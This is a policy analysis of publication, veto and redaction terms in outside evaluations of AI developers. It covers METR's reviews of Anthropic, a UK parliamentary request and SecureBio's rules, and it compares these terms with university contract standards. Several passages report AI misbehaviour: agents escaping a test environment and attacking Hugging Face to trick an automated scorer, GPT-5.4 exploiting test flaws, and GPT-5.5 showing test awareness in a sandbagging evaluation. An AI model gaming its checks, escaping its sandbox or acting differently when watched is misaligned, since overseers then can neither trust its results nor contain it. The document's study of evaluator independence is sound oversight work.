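Five days after the announcement, METR published a review that it had agreed to on older terms. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed that Anthropic could veto the review and redact any part of it. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers made minor changes in response to its feedback but did not change their conclusions. They expected different terms in future. Their disclosure shows that Anthropic had a full approval right over at least one review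 in 2026, which partly answers a question left open by its response to the Future of Life Institute's July survey.

METR published two more documents on 5 November. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered another part of the August risk report that Jurkovic and colleagues had reviewed. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from both documents, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing information. METR attributes these two rights to its approach to transparency, which it included in an October statement on its work with AI companies.

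| METR publication | Could a company stop it? | What a company could remove | What METR told readers about removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-company pilot, May 2026 | No, but a company could leave before clearing any information | Any non-public information about itself | Noted only those highly relevant to its conclusions |
| Review of the misalignment section, 20 October 2026 | Yes | Any part of the text | Anthropic removed nothing |
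| Acceleration assessment, 5 November 2026 | METR lists no such right | Any non-public information | Anthropic removed most of the best evidence |
| Review of the automated R&D section, 5 November 2026 | METR lists no such right | Any non-public information | Described every removal important to its conclusions |

The number of redactions is a poor measure of an evaluator's freedom. Anthropic had a veto over the review by Jurkovic and colleagues but removed nothing from it, while it removed a great deal from the November team's evaluation, over which it apparently had no veto. This is probably because the two teams had different levels of access. Jurkovic and colleagues wrote a fairly light review based only on Anthropic's internal risk report, while the November team saw extensive private data and so had far more to reveal.

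In the November review, METR was able to publish a disagreement with Anthropic that was awkward for the company. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of mid-July were low, but it thought those models had plausibly crossed a threshold that Anthropic had set as an early warning.

### What Anthropic removed

The November assessment was a harder test of the new terms. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR published a week after the work ended, so redaction cannot have delayed the report much.

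METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching them. METR listed important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Bot Mutiny describes the missing items as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (gains from better methods rather than more computing power), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR found some redactions hard to describe clearly without revealing the information Anthropic wanted to protect, so a right to disclose redactions is less useful in those cases.

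Readers can examine part of the argument. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that a composite of benchmark scores rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. Other reasonable assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR also relied on private evidence for its overall judgement, and its team was not unanimous. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. At 1.3 times the old rate, Anthropic would make a year's worth of its earlier progress in about nine months. At 3 times, it would need four months. Those are very different situations for anyone trying to regulate the company, and the public evidence does little to show which is closer to the truth.

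The private evidence might not settle the matter either. METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were uncertain about it. That makes the redactions more of a problem, because it would help to have more experts look at evidence they could reasonably disagree about. If the evidence had been clear, readers would lose little by trusting METR's summary.

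Anthropic told METR that it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". In a post reported by the Associated Press and summarised by Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the removed details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

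Estimates of algorithmic progress could plausibly be useful to a competitor, because a rival that knew which kinds of research had paid off could copy them. Even a list of bottlenecks might help a rival decide where to invest. It is less clear that every intermediate measure would be useful, and only METR and Anthropic can compare the removed passages with the reason given for removing them. According to Brinsa, METR recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, and said readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

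Some evidence suggests that Anthropic did not use its redaction right to avoid embarrassment. In August, it said in the public version of a document that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version was less certain, giving a central estimate just below two and adding that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic let METR publish this comparison of its private and public statements. In the gpt-oss review a year earlier, OpenAI had asked METR to delete a mention of differences between a draft and the published paper.

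The right to redact is still worded broadly. A conclusion that METR draws from secret records is non-public until METR publishes it, so a company could try to redact the conclusion as well as the evidence. EconoTimes describes Anthropic's power as covering certain sensitive findings, which sounds broader than a power to redact facts. According to Brinsa, METR kept sole control of its methods and conclusions, and that protection matters more than the promise to disclose redactions. An agreement that permits the removal of "any non-public information" should therefore explicitly exempt the evaluator's conclusions.

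METR also has reasons to be restrained in its criticism. Bot Mutiny reports that METR acknowledged that objecting to redactions could affect its future access to companies. Without that access, an evaluator could still test released models, but it could not repeat a study like the one in November. One member of the team had also discussed a job with Anthropic during the period, received an offer and declined it, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

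Few people, possibly even within METR, can check METR's reading of the private evidence. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public to internally siloed. These controls make a leak less likely, which presumably helps persuade companies to share their records. They may also keep the data from some colleagues who could have spotted an error.

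### Parliament asks for the full text

On 27 November, Liam Byrne, chair of the British parliamentary committee that covers business and science, wrote to Pip White, who heads Anthropic in Britain and Ireland. Byrne wanted the unredacted acceleration report by 4 December or an explanation of each redaction, according to Faisal (2026), in *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report*.

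Anthropic refused to hand over the report. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, a reply sent on the day of the deadline, White (2026) wrote that the missing information was highly commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White said the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify. White called this a trade-off that Anthropic continued to assess.

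The letter gives one reason for all the redactions. METR had already published a list of the kinds of evidence it could not discuss, so Anthropic could have explained how a competitor might use each kind without revealing a secret.

Byrne (2026) replied the same day in a second letter under the same title, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but argued that Anthropic could still show it to a committee in confidence. Byrne also thought Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety.

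Byrne's narrower request is harder to refuse on the grounds Anthropic gave, since a confidential copy would not reach other developers unless somebody leaked it. The risk of a leak grows with each reader, though, and members of Parliament would probably need technical advisers to interpret the data. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that already works with Anthropic on the safety of its models, might be a more suitable reader. But it would not be a fully independent check on METR, because METR lists the institute among its funders.

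### Criticism that needs fewer secrets

METR had published a sharper criticism of Anthropic in May, and readers could follow most of it. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed with that conclusion but found that the report did not adequately support it.

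Many of METR's objections concerned a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. The sample was small, the questions were not detailed enough, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. METR also thought the argument did not account for the possibility of AI speeding up research substantially before it automated the whole process. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone, but evidence that appeared after the model's release persuaded it that the risk was very low.

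METR published two versions of the review. The original assessed the report as METR received it, and the update accounted for changes that METR expected Anthropic to make. METR recommended that readers use the original and promised a further update if the revised report contained changes that materially affected its opinion. Companies that see criticism in advance can correct their own documents, which is welcome, but publishing both versions was a good precaution because the updated review alone might have hidden how weak the first version of the report was.

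The May review and the November assessment suggest that a redaction right damages some kinds of work more than others. Readers can understand why a small survey is weak evidence without seeing the company's records. In November, however, METR was producing its own estimate from those records, so Anthropic's redactions removed much of the support for the main number. A broad redaction right does modest harm to the work of an evaluator that mainly checks a developer's published reasoning, but much more to the work of one that measures something inside the company.

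According to METR's May review, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), Anthropic's report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests and the staff survey. METR did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave this evidence out, and Anthropic had not asked it to comment on any specific redactions, so METR could not vouch for the omissions. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), by contrast, METR received both redacted and unredacted drafts and could compare them.

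### AEF-1 and SecureBio's rules

METR negotiates its terms with each company, but evaluators have also begun to write common rules. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of outside evaluators, has a standard called AEF-1. SecureBio, which tests whether AI models create biological risks, helped develop the standard and has adopted it. METR also contributed, according to its *Careers* page.

SecureBio says it applies the standard along with some further rules of its own. It keeps control of its methods, analysis, interpretation and writing. It sends the developer a report before publication so that the developer can identify confidential business information for redaction. Developers have "no authority to redact our results to conceal performance or unfavorable findings". If SecureBio redacts something, it says whether the removal materially affects its conclusions.

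Under these rules, the developer proposes a redaction and SecureBio appears to decide whether to make it. In METR's November agreement, Anthropic had the right to decide. The difference would matter most when the two sides disagree about whether a fact is a business secret.

The ban on concealing unfavourable findings is a valuable addition, but it may be hard to apply. For example, Anthropic removed estimates of algorithmic progress from METR's assessment on the grounds that they could help a competitor. They could, but they also described how well the company's research was going, so removing them concealed performance. A rule based on the purpose of a redaction requires the evaluator to judge the company's motives, and a company with mixed motives can always cite the respectable one. A rule that certain results must appear in some form would be easier to apply. For example, the company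 could give a range where the exact figure would reveal a secret.

SecureBio also withholds dangerous information on its own initiative, because a report on whether a model can help someone make a pathogen could itself help them do so. It decides what to withhold by using a list called the BioTIER refusal set, consulting people from universities, civil society and governments, or both. These outside checks make it harder to leave out an awkward result by calling it too dangerous to publish.

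SecureBio withholds some information from developers so that they can't train their models to do well on particular tasks. It keeps a private set of test questions, does not share solutions to its other private questions, and reports only overall scores. This makes the scores more trustworthy, but leaves a developer that suspects an error with less to check.

When SecureBio decides that public disclosure is appropriate, it publishes its own report or statement alongside the company's, to keep the company from taking SecureBio's findings out of context. This would help in the situation Google DeepMind described to the Future of Life Institute, in which readers had only the company's summary of the outside tests. SecureBio could still decide to leave a finding unpublished.

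AEF-1 is a commitment by evaluators, and it binds a developer only if the developer has agreed to it in a contract. SecureBio has tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol before release. If its contract resembles the excerpts that OpenAI has published, OpenAI could refuse permission for a report, even though SecureBio's rules give developers no such power. SecureBio would then have to persuade OpenAI, decline the work, or break either its contract or its own rules. Evaluators can avoid this by writing the standard into the contract before they start. Developers would be more likely to agree if all qualified evaluators insisted on the same terms.

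### Limits set through scope

A developer can also influence what the public learns by deciding what the evaluator may study. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to investigate only the events of 7 to 13 July (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

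That week included the most important part of the attack. OpenAI gave the investigators, METR and Redwood, about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning and let them speak to staff. In their 91-page report, they found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how a test's automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it. Many people had assumed that the agents were trying to steal the test's answers, but the agents could already produce those. Having a narrow question probably helped METR and Redwood publish this by 26 August.

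The activity that led to the attack had begun in May, but OpenAI did not find evidence that its agents were responsible until 20 July. Forlini notes that OpenAI's own report covers the period before the attack and the days after it. Readers who want to know why nobody stopped the agents earlier, or how well the company responded once it knew, therefore depend largely on OpenAI's account. This would be true even if METR and Redwood had been completely free to publish.

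METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped this check midway through the project, before METR had reached any conclusion, so there was no finding to redact. The change is public because METR disclosed it, although METR's stated right to report redactions would not clearly cover a cancelled question.

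Anthropic could also decline individual requests for information, according to Brinsa, though METR got more access than it had expected. METR set some of the limits itself, working from records and interviews rather than asking to try the unreleased models.

An evaluator cannot investigate everything, and a company has legitimate reasons to limit how long outsiders spend in its offices and what they see. But the evaluator can tell readers which limits it chose and which the company imposed. SecureBio's rules partly do this. It discloses which model versions it could test and for how long, and says in its public report if it thinks it had too little access to assess something relevant. Incident investigators could likewise list the dates, records and people they asked for but did not get.

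## Do AI access agreements meet the academic baseline?

A researcher who studies a released AI model is about as free to publish as one with a good university contract. An outside evaluator who tests a model before release is much less free under OpenAI's published terms. METR's 2026 agreements without a veto fall in between, because the companies could still remove a wide range of facts.

The table applies the five tests of the academic baseline to each kind of access. The first three columns are based on OpenAI's terms, and the last covers METR's four-company pilot and the two documents about Anthropic that METR published on 5 November 2026.

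| Test | Released model | Early access | Testing under an approval right | Redaction without approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed time limit | Passes: no review before publication | Passes: the additional terms contain no review | Not public: the published clause has no deadline | Not public |
| Silence does not block | Passes: authors need no reply | Passes for the same reason | Fails: the evaluator needs approval in writing | Not public for Anthropic; in the pilot, companies had to clear non-public facts first |
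| Review only for secrets and patents | Passes: no review | Passes: no review | Fails: the clause lists no grounds, and OpenAI also checks accuracy | Fails: a company may remove any non-public information about itself |
| No approval right | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes: METR lists no veto |
| Results not confidential | Passes | Unclear: depends on OpenAI's Business Terms | Fails for unreleased models and, in one excerpt, for all the evaluator's work | Unclear: METR controls its conclusions, but its figures may draw on non-public records |

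The "not public" entries reflect how developers usually arrange this work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes independent audits of the companies that build the most capable models. It reports that evaluators almost always work under confidential, individually negotiated contracts, and that regulators and the public rarely see the publication terms. Its authors include staff of METR and Apollo Research, who know these contracts first-hand but would also benefit from a larger market for audits.

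A released model passes all five tests because the developer has no say over the paper. But the baseline assumes that the researcher can finish the study, and a developer can close the researcher's account halfway through. Brundage and colleagues recommend safe harbours that would protect good-faith testers from lawsuits and account suspensions if they disclose flaws responsibly and do not misuse what they find. Developers could offer most of this now by publishing testing permissions and promising not to retaliate.

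SecureBio's own rules are closer to the baseline than METR's agreements, and would pass the third and fourth tests if a developer accepted those rules in a contract.

### The battery paper under OpenAI's clause

Suppose the battery company had used OpenAI's wording, with its unreleased additive in place of an unreleased model, and the group again emailed its paper on Monday 1 February 2027. Under the Ohio template, the group could submit the paper on 4 March if the company said nothing, or on 3 May if it objected on the last day to protect a patent.

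Neither date matters under OpenAI's clause, because the authors have to wait until the company approves the paper in writing. The company does not have to name a secret or plan a patent to justify the wait. The clause covers "any publication or disclosure", which includes sending a thesis to an outside examiner. The student whose thesis is due on 14 May would therefore need permission too, and she could not tell the university when she would have it.

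Both the formula and the finding about lost capacity would be confidential. The group discovered the lost capacity by using an unreleased product, and under OpenAI's first excerpt such discoveries are the company's confidential information. The coating would probably be confidential for the same reason.

Suppose the company starts selling the same additive on 1 April. Under the first excerpt, the loss of capacity stops being confidential if the group proposes to publish after that date, but the group still needs written approval. Under the second, the launch changes very little, because the group's work remains confidential until it becomes public through no fault of the group. Selling the additive does not make the group's measurements public, but a rival laboratory could buy some, repeat the experiment and publish first.

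The third excerpt, which covers a "Researcher", is much less restrictive. From 1 April, the group could include results from the commercially available additive in a non-commercial paper without approval, a month earlier than under the Ohio template's longest hold. If the company never sold the additive, the group would have to get approval or wait. Information that the company disclosed on 1 February 2027 would generally stop being confidential two years later, which is 21 months after the last Ohio date. The formula would stay protected for as long as it was a trade secret.

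The first excerpt also suggests that the developer sometimes owns the evaluator's work, since it provides for OpenAI to license the work back for research and teaching. Company ownership is compatible with the baseline if the researchers keep an unconditional right to publish, but here the licence depends on the company's approval.

### Whether a university could sign it

Harvard, Stanford and Toronto could not sign the first excerpt without changes, because their policies have no provision for a permanent veto. Rochester, Oregon and Colorado Boulder would need an exception to sign it. Requesting one at Boulder could be a problem, because the university's policy makes each petition an open document, while OpenAI's second excerpt makes the agreement's terms confidential.

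Indiana University's policy is harder to apply. The university refuses research funding that makes publication conditional on the funder's approval, as a paid contract on OpenAI's terms would. But the policy exempts services, and OpenAI's contract calls the evaluator a "Supplier" who performs "Services". Those labels should not exempt the contract, because a study of whether a new model deceives its users is plainly research under Indiana's definition.

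A professor might also rely on the exemption for research that serves the public good instead of a single sponsor's private benefit. Many safety studies could argue strongly for it. But that would be perverse, because the university would more readily accept a veto over findings that the public had more reason to want.

Indiana requires no exception if the negotiated contract lets faculty publish their own intellectual contributions and restricts only what the sponsor contributed. An AI agreement that let the developer remove its own secrets would meet this standard. One that let the developer remove "any non-public information" might not, because that could include a measurement the professor made.

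If none of the exemptions applied, the professor would have to persuade a dean to set aside Indiana's presumption against commercial restrictions with no public value. The professor could argue that no outsider would test the model without the restriction. That is a fair argument for the study, but the presumption concerns the restriction, so the developer would have to explain why the public benefits from its power to refuse publication when a right to remove secrets would also make the study possible.

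The dean would also have to consider how colleagues could assess the work for promotion. Indiana suggests that a non-disclosure agreement might let a faculty committee or an outside reviewer read restricted research. Under OpenAI's wording, the university would need the company's permission for that too.

### Access that the policy may not reach

Most university policies on publication date from a time when a company's influence came with a grant. An AI developer may provide only access, and may give it to a professor rather than the university.

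Indiana's prohibition concerns funding that depends on the funder's approval. If a federal agency pays for a study and a developer supplies the model free, the study is funded, but not by the developer, so the prohibition might not cover the developer's veto. Stanford's policy avoids this problem because it also covers outsiders who supply only confidential information.

Free use of a model may count as funding. OpenAI lists API credits as compensation for evaluators, along with direct payment. A contracts office could reasonably treat $50,000 of credits like a $50,000 grant, particularly if the research budget would otherwise have paid for them. The argument is weaker for early access to a model that nobody can buy, because that access has no price. Universities could avoid the question by writing policies that cover access and data as well as money.

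A professor who accepts a developer's terms online may never send them to the contracts office. At universities where only certain offices can sign contracts, the professor's acceptance may not bind the university, but the developer could still hold the professor to the terms. This makes little difference for a released model, since OpenAI's publication policy leaves authors free to publish. It matters more for early access, where the professor needs to read the additional terms together with the general ones. If those terms made the model's behaviour confidential, the university might learn of the restriction only when the paper was ready.

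A professor who becomes a developer's contractor, as Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research did at Anthropic, signs a consulting agreement that does not include the university. Indiana's rule covers funding that the university accepts, so it may not apply, and Boulder's policy excludes personal consulting outside university facilities. Many medical schools would not have reviewed such a contract when Mello and her colleagues surveyed them in 2011. The university has a stronger reason to intervene if the professor uses its computers or involves a student, whose thesis chapter could then depend on a contract she has never seen.

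### What EU rules add

The European Union gives some researchers access to company data under rules that do not depend on the companies' goodwill. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets the procedures by which very large online platforms and search engines share data with vetted researchers. The regulation is meant to support research on systemic risks in the EU and on measures to reduce them, according to the European Commission's *Commission adopts delegated act on data access under the Digital Services Act* (2025). It entered into force on 29 October 2025, according to *Technical conditions and procedures under which providers of very large online platforms*, from Bulgaria's Communications Regulation Commission. Researchers can now apply for non-public data.

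These rules would help someone study an AI model only if it formed part of such a platform or search engine. The *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025), from the Irish media regulator Coimisiún na Meán, warns that researchers may also need a data-sharing agreement, and perhaps a non-disclosure agreement if the data are commercially sensitive. The definition of confidential information in such an agreement deserves as careful a reading as in a university contract, because it could cover the findings as well as the data.

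The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission deeper access for its own evaluations, through APIs and other technical means, including source code. The Future of Life Institute (2026) reports that a draft of the detailed rules would extend this to model weights, the computers that run the model, and every level of access that a provider gives its own employees. A university group could not use these powers to get access, or to publish a paper that a developer had refused to approve.

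The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is more relevant to outside evaluators. Developers can choose to follow it to meet their duties under the Act, and its safety and security chapter covers only the most advanced models. Brundage and colleagues explain that companies that sign it must undergo independent outside evaluation, including monitoring after release, if they can find qualified evaluators. In return, they are presumed to comply with the Act. Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed when that paper appeared in January 2026.

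A duty to accept outside tests does not by itself give the tester a right to publish. If a developer has signed the code, its evaluator should check the chapter's terms on outside evaluation before accepting an approval clause, because the developer would find it awkward to insist on a clause that conflicted with the code.

### Is the baseline the right measure?

AI developers have reasonable arguments against applying university rules to the testing of unreleased models. One is that testing is a service. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes three reasons for bringing in outsiders: to confirm the developer's own tests, to examine the model with different methods, or to add expertise the developer's staff lacks. The report does not set a review period or give the outsiders a right to publish.

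The comparison with a paid service is fair for the third kind of work. If a biologist designs a test for a developer's internal use, the contract can reasonably keep the results private, as it could if a university laboratory measured the strength of a company's steel. But the other two kinds of work are meant partly to persuade people outside the company that its safety claims are sound, so those people have to know what the tester found.

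Payment does not settle the matter either. Companies pay their financial auditors, but those auditors have duties to investors and the public that come before the client's wishes. Brundage and colleagues also use auditing as a warning. Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal, paid its auditor Arthur Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, so the firm had a lot to lose by displeasing it. A fee makes a company's control over the conclusions more dangerous, because the evaluator already has a reason to soften its criticism.

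A practical rule would be that if a developer publicly cites an outsider's work as evidence that a model is safe, the outsider should be free to publish a separate account. The rule would not apply to internal consulting. Developers would also need to disclose every outside safety test they commission, since a company could otherwise order five tests and cite only the two with favorable results.

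#### More valuable secrets

An AI developer may have more to lose from a leak than a battery company. The Frontier Model Forum wants evaluators to receive only the minimum information necessary, sign confidentiality agreements and show that they can protect what they see. It is particularly concerned about training data and model weights. Anyone who stole the weights could run the model without having paid to develop it.

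This justifies strict security and a firm right to remove secrets, but it does little to justify an approval right, because an evaluator can report that a model cheated on a test without publishing the model's weights. The METR reports published in 2026 without a veto suggest that several developers can accept this distinction.

Redaction is harder when the confidential detail is also the evidence. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives two examples of how much one detail can matter. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could handle software tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had exploited flaws in some of the tests, and the estimate fell to about six hours. Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly to avoid being blocked or retrained. The model answered correctly, but in 52% of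 the samples, and in none of the comparison samples, its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it knew it was in a test.

OpenAI discussed both details openly, and it recommends that evaluators report how they obtained and checked a result. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* also advises evaluators to explain what a test was for and what kind of use it represented. But OpenAI's recommendation is subject to security and confidentiality concerns. A developer with a broad redaction right could remove the 52% figure while letting Apollo publish the correct answers. The remaining text would be true, but it would leave readers too confident in the model.

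A better clause would let the evaluator publish its conclusions and, at least in general terms, any fact that would substantially change how a reader understood them. Brundage and colleagues add that an auditor who has seen the full text can tell readers whether the redactions were reasonable, as METR did in its 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report. Readers then have to trust the auditor, but that is better than trusting the company to judge its own redactions.

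#### Findings that could help an attacker

The academic baseline lets a sponsor delay or remove material only to protect secrets or patents. This leaves a gap, because a method of making a model help with a biological weapon may be neither secret nor patentable. The same may be true of a way around a safeguard that the evaluator discovered without confidential information from the developer. A developer should not have to let an evaluator publish such details just because the developer did not supply them.

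Contracts for AI testing therefore need a third ground for review, limited to information that would give an attacker substantial practical help. A short delay may be enough for a software flaw that the developer can repair, while instructions for making a pathogen may have to remain unpublished permanently. In both cases, the evaluator could normally still report that the danger exists and how serious it is.

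The developer should not be the only one to decide which results are too dangerous to publish, because it could call an embarrassing result dangerous. SecureBio's practice of consulting outsiders is one solution. Brundage and colleagues accept that legitimate hazards justify some secrecy, but think these hazards come nowhere near explaining how little companies and evaluators now publish.

#### Models that never reach the public

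A developer may change a model before releasing it. If an evaluator reported a serious flaw in March and the developer fixed it before the April release, customers might still blame the released model for it. A developer can therefore reasonably ask an evaluator to wait for the release before publishing, much as a trial sponsor can ask a hospital to wait for the joint paper.

The wait needs an end date for the same reason. A company may cancel the release or use the model only internally. Brundage and colleagues argue that a model can cause harm without reaching customers, so an unlimited wait could keep findings about some of the models that matter most unpublished. One solution would be to let the evaluator publish on release or after a fixed number of days, whichever comes first, and identify the version it tested.

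The review period should probably be shorter than in a university contract. The standard 90 days mainly allow time for patent filings, which an AI evaluation seldom involves. Brundage and colleagues note that changes to an AI system can make an audit's conclusion misleading within days or weeks. After a long delay, even an accurate report could describe a model the company has already replaced. OpenAI took at most 16 days to review METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, so a 30-day limit on ordinary review would not be burdensome.

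#### Critics who need access again

One reason to keep the ban on vetoes is that evaluators have few choices about whom to work with. A chemist who falls out with one battery company can work with another, but an evaluator who wants to study Claude before its release can get access only from Anthropic. Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators may feel pressure to soften their findings because future access depends on good relations with the developer.

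Removing the veto would not end that pressure, because the developer could still decline to invite a critic back, but it would let an evaluator willing to lose its access publish what it had found. Standard contract terms would help further, because a developer could not then choose whichever evaluator demanded the least.

#### An auditor's report instead of a paper

Brundage and colleagues propose terms that are looser than the baseline in one way and stricter in others. Their audits might not produce a full public report. The company's board and senior executives, and in some cases regulators, would receive the complete text. The company could publish a summary, with a statement from the auditor that the summary was fair. The public would also have to receive the audit's scope, its conclusions and the level of confidence in them.

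This arrangement would be bad for a university researcher, whose work is meant to end in a paper that others can examine. It better suits a professional auditor who needs to see a company's most sensitive records. The auditor's statement is useful only if the auditor can refuse to give it and publicly explain why. Otherwise, the statement could become much like the company summaries Google DeepMind already publishes.

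The proposal handles disagreements better than most university contracts do. The company could correct factual errors, supply missing evidence and respond to preliminary conclusions at fixed points. The auditor would record the company's objections but keep control of the conclusions. If the two sides could not agree about a redaction, they would go to arbitration or, in time, to a body that sets standards for auditors.

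Arbitration is fairer than letting the company decide, but it can be slow. Immune Response took a year to withdraw its demand for money from James Kahn and his university. An AI company could release several new models in that time. The contract should let the auditor publish the conclusions and the undisputed evidence immediately, while the arbitrator considers only the disputed passages.
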